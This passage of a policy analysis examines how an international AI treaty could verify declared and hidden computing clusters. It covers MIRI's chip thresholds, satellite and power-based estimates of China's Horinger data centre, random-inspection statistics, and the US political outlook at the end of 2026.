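The use of a data centre can also change without any change to the building. Converting a warehouse into a plutonium laboratory takes shielding, ventilation and months of work, but the same rack of accelerators can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. A state would do better to declare capacity, which stays accurate for months, than use, which might change by the next day. Power measurements might help to verify use, because training and ordinary operation draw power in different patterns. Parshall cites a 2026 study that could distinguish the two from the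 power readings of a whole facility.

### Which clusters would count

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

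Each state would have 120 days to submit a register giving the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The United States and China would each have a veto over the body that runs the system, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the larger permitted runs in writing.

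MIRI chose 16 as the threshold because 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. That many chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, which means few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident.

Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft treaty with, among others, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which would both require licences for clusters above a certain speed. Another study in their comparison, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, leaves the threshold open and concentrates on how states could check one another. Its approach combines on-site inspectors, cameras and challenge inspections with satellite images, power monitoring, interviews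 and whistleblower protection.

Some governments already require something close to such declarations. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report every year. Since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May, the same as for the Protocol's updates. Operators report floor area, installed power, and electricity and water use, but not how many accelerators they have. The EU publishes only aggregated figures, and the directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

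In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American companies with computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second report to it quarterly. The proposal was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before the bureau had finished the rule.

The table converts these limits into H100s.

| Law or proposal | Limit for clusters or sites | Approximate number of H100s | Largest training run allowed (operations) |
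|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 10²⁴ |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 100 | 10²⁷ |
| EU directive | 500 kW | 400 to 500 | No limit |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 1,000 | 10²⁷ |
| US proposal of 2024 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000 to 100,000 | No limit |

The American limit would have covered only a handful of the largest clusters, while MIRI's would cover many universities and small companies. MIRI expects that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Under MIRI's timetable, authorities would introduce monitoring in stages, starting with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years.

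Setting the declaration threshold at around 500 H100s and lowering it later seems most practical. European data centres of this size already send their governments an annual report, so adding the number and model of their accelerators would take little extra work.

### Estimating a data centre from outside

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn about a data centre without a declaration. It is about the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia mentioned above, one of China's largest AI data centres.

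The researchers started with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building show roughly how much computing equipment it can hold. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, so the researchers concluded that these buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. A declaration that called every building a "data hall" would have been accurate but would have hidden this difference, so the cooling field should apply to each building separately.

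Four finished buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of equipment. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported figure for the surrounding district:

286 MW × 0.76 = about 217 MW

One of the four buildings was not yet running, which left about 170 MW. The researchers judged this from small details in images. In some, the fans on the cooling towers had coloured "ghosts", which show that the fans were turning. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a tower, and another showed parked cars outside a building.

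Finally, Cottier and Bye worked out which chips were inside, using Huawei's estimated sales and a four-month delay between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A data centre's estimated computing capacity depends heavily on which chip it uses. At Horinger, each H100-equivalent needs about 2.1 kW. If an analyst assumed that the same 170 MW supplied H100 servers at their full rating of about 1.28 kW per chip, the estimate would be 133,000 H100-equivalents. With a recent liquid-cooled Nvidia model, which needs about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent, it would be 258,000. A declaration of the chip model would provide the information that an image of the roof cannot, and a short visit could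 confirm it.

Epoch AI's 90% range for the total at Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If China declared 10,000, other governments would have good reason to object. But if it declared 81,000 and actually had 141,000, the declaration would match the best outside estimate, and the hidden 60,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days at 8-bit precision. Outside estimates are good enough to show which sites deserve a visit and to reveal a very large false declaration, but they are much too rough to replace a count of the chips.

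### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Horinger was easy to find because Huawei did not hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection gets harder as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
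| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every one in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four below that level. Four is too few to show exactly where the program stops working, but the difference in cooling equipment between larger and smaller sites makes the result believable.

Permits and company documents also help locate data centres. Epoch AI combined them with satellite images and found sites that house 15% of the world's AI chips. That share is low, but Epoch AI is a research group rather than an intelligence agency, and it searched only for large, visible facilities.

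Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites if the government cooperates. An island of 16 H100s, including its cooling, uses about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Parshall estimates that only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. Most of those use far less at night than by day. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a load nearly as flat as a data centre's.

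Electricity companies already search for loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, at about 4,000 sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total recorded by its customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%. In its draft treaty, MIRI expects power monitoring to help only with clusters of 10,000 or more chips. This is probably right for an outsider looking at transmission lines, but a government with access to its own meters can apparently detect much smaller clusters.

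The more careful approach is to hide an island behind the meter of a factory or hospital that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips in this way, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. If N sites could hide an island, K of them do, and inspectors visit n, the chance that they miss every island is approximately:

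(1 − n / N)^K

A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 131 islands. Inspectors would need to make about 2,650 visits a year for two years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At that rate, they would find the first island after about eight months on average, long before the run was complete.

| Size of the run (operations) | Islands of 16 H100s | Visits needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
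| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. Small runs are harder to catch than large ones, which becomes a problem as algorithms improve. If the same result took a sixth of the computing power a year later, 22 islands would be enough, and the number of visits needed would rise to about 15,000 a year. A year after that, four islands would be enough, and inspectors would need to make more than 60,000 visits a year. A treaty that also restricted research, as MIRI's would, might slow the improvement in algorithms.

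These figures assume that a visit to the right building always uncovers the island. An inspector could easily walk past two server racks in a large factory. But the study also leaves out the technicians, electricians and landlords who would know about 131 unusual installations, any of whom might report them.

More seriously, the method relies on honest electricity data. It would work well against a company hiding chips from its own government, but a government hiding a cluster from other countries could falsify the records or build an off-grid power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals them. International inspectors would need the right to choose buildings at random, but the Protocol's negotiators refused to let the IAEA visit randomly chosen workshops, even declared ones.

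### Whether the declaration would be a target list

Some governments will object that a list of data centres, with their coordinates and power connections, would help an enemy plan an attack. This fear is reasonable given Iran's experience.

The list would reveal little about the largest sites, since Epoch AI has published dated satellite observations of Horinger. It would reveal more about smaller sites, and about things that satellite images do not show, such as which hall holds the best chips and who rents them.

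The objection is strongest against MIRI's draft treaty, which would gather chips into fewer places partly because they are then easier to "surveil and disable if necessary". This would deter a government from cheating. But an honest government that expected a false accusation would be giving the locations of its data centres to the states most likely to act on that accusation.

The usual reply is that the recipients can keep the list secret. MIRI cites START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, the two sides exchanged classified coordinates and site diagrams for those weapons, which were surely more sensitive than data centres. But each side could retaliate if the other misused the information, which a small country with one large data centre could not do. The precedent therefore supports an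 exchange between the United States and China better than a register open to a hundred governments.

A state can also limit what information leaves the country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how to check rules on large-scale AI, considers declarations of who owns computing power less sensitive than declarations of how they use it, and suggests that privacy technology could protect both. For example, the state could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each entry and reveal the entry only when they select it. The state could not alter the entry later without changing the fingerprint. However, inspectors could not compare the whole list with satellite images to find missing sites. It would make more sense to declare the locations of large sites to the inspectors and keep the details of tenants and power connections on the premises, where inspectors could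 read them but not take copies.

### The politics at the end of 2026

No government has proposed such a treaty, but people in the AI industry have begun to ask for the tools it would need. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. The letter does not mention data centres. It leaves open what the tools should be, which is partly why its signatories could agree on it.

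Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing of the most advanced development.

None of the five is a duty to declare data centres, though such a duty would make the speed limits easier to enforce. Evaluators inside a company can see what it does with the computing power they know about, but they would have trouble noticing a cluster that the company rented through a subsidiary.

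*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One reason for suspicion is that a leading company would be helping to write the rules for its competitors. The suspicion is reasonable for complicated requirements that only a rich company can meet. It applies less to declarations of large clusters, because the richest companies would do most of the reporting.

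MIRI and Amodei disagree about how far to go. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. MIRI also thinks an American pause alone would achieve little, estimating that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. It concludes that both countries should stop together and verify it, whereas Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

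American legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist. A domestic reporting law for large clusters therefore looks possible within a couple of years, but a treaty with MIRI's threshold does not.

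The United States and China might agree to a more modest exchange sooner. In September 2026 they took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Under an early stage of MIRI's plan, they would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centres once a year. Each can already see most of the other's largest sites from space, so neither would reveal much. They could begin with sites above 10 MW and try to explain any entry that differed widely from the other side's estimate.
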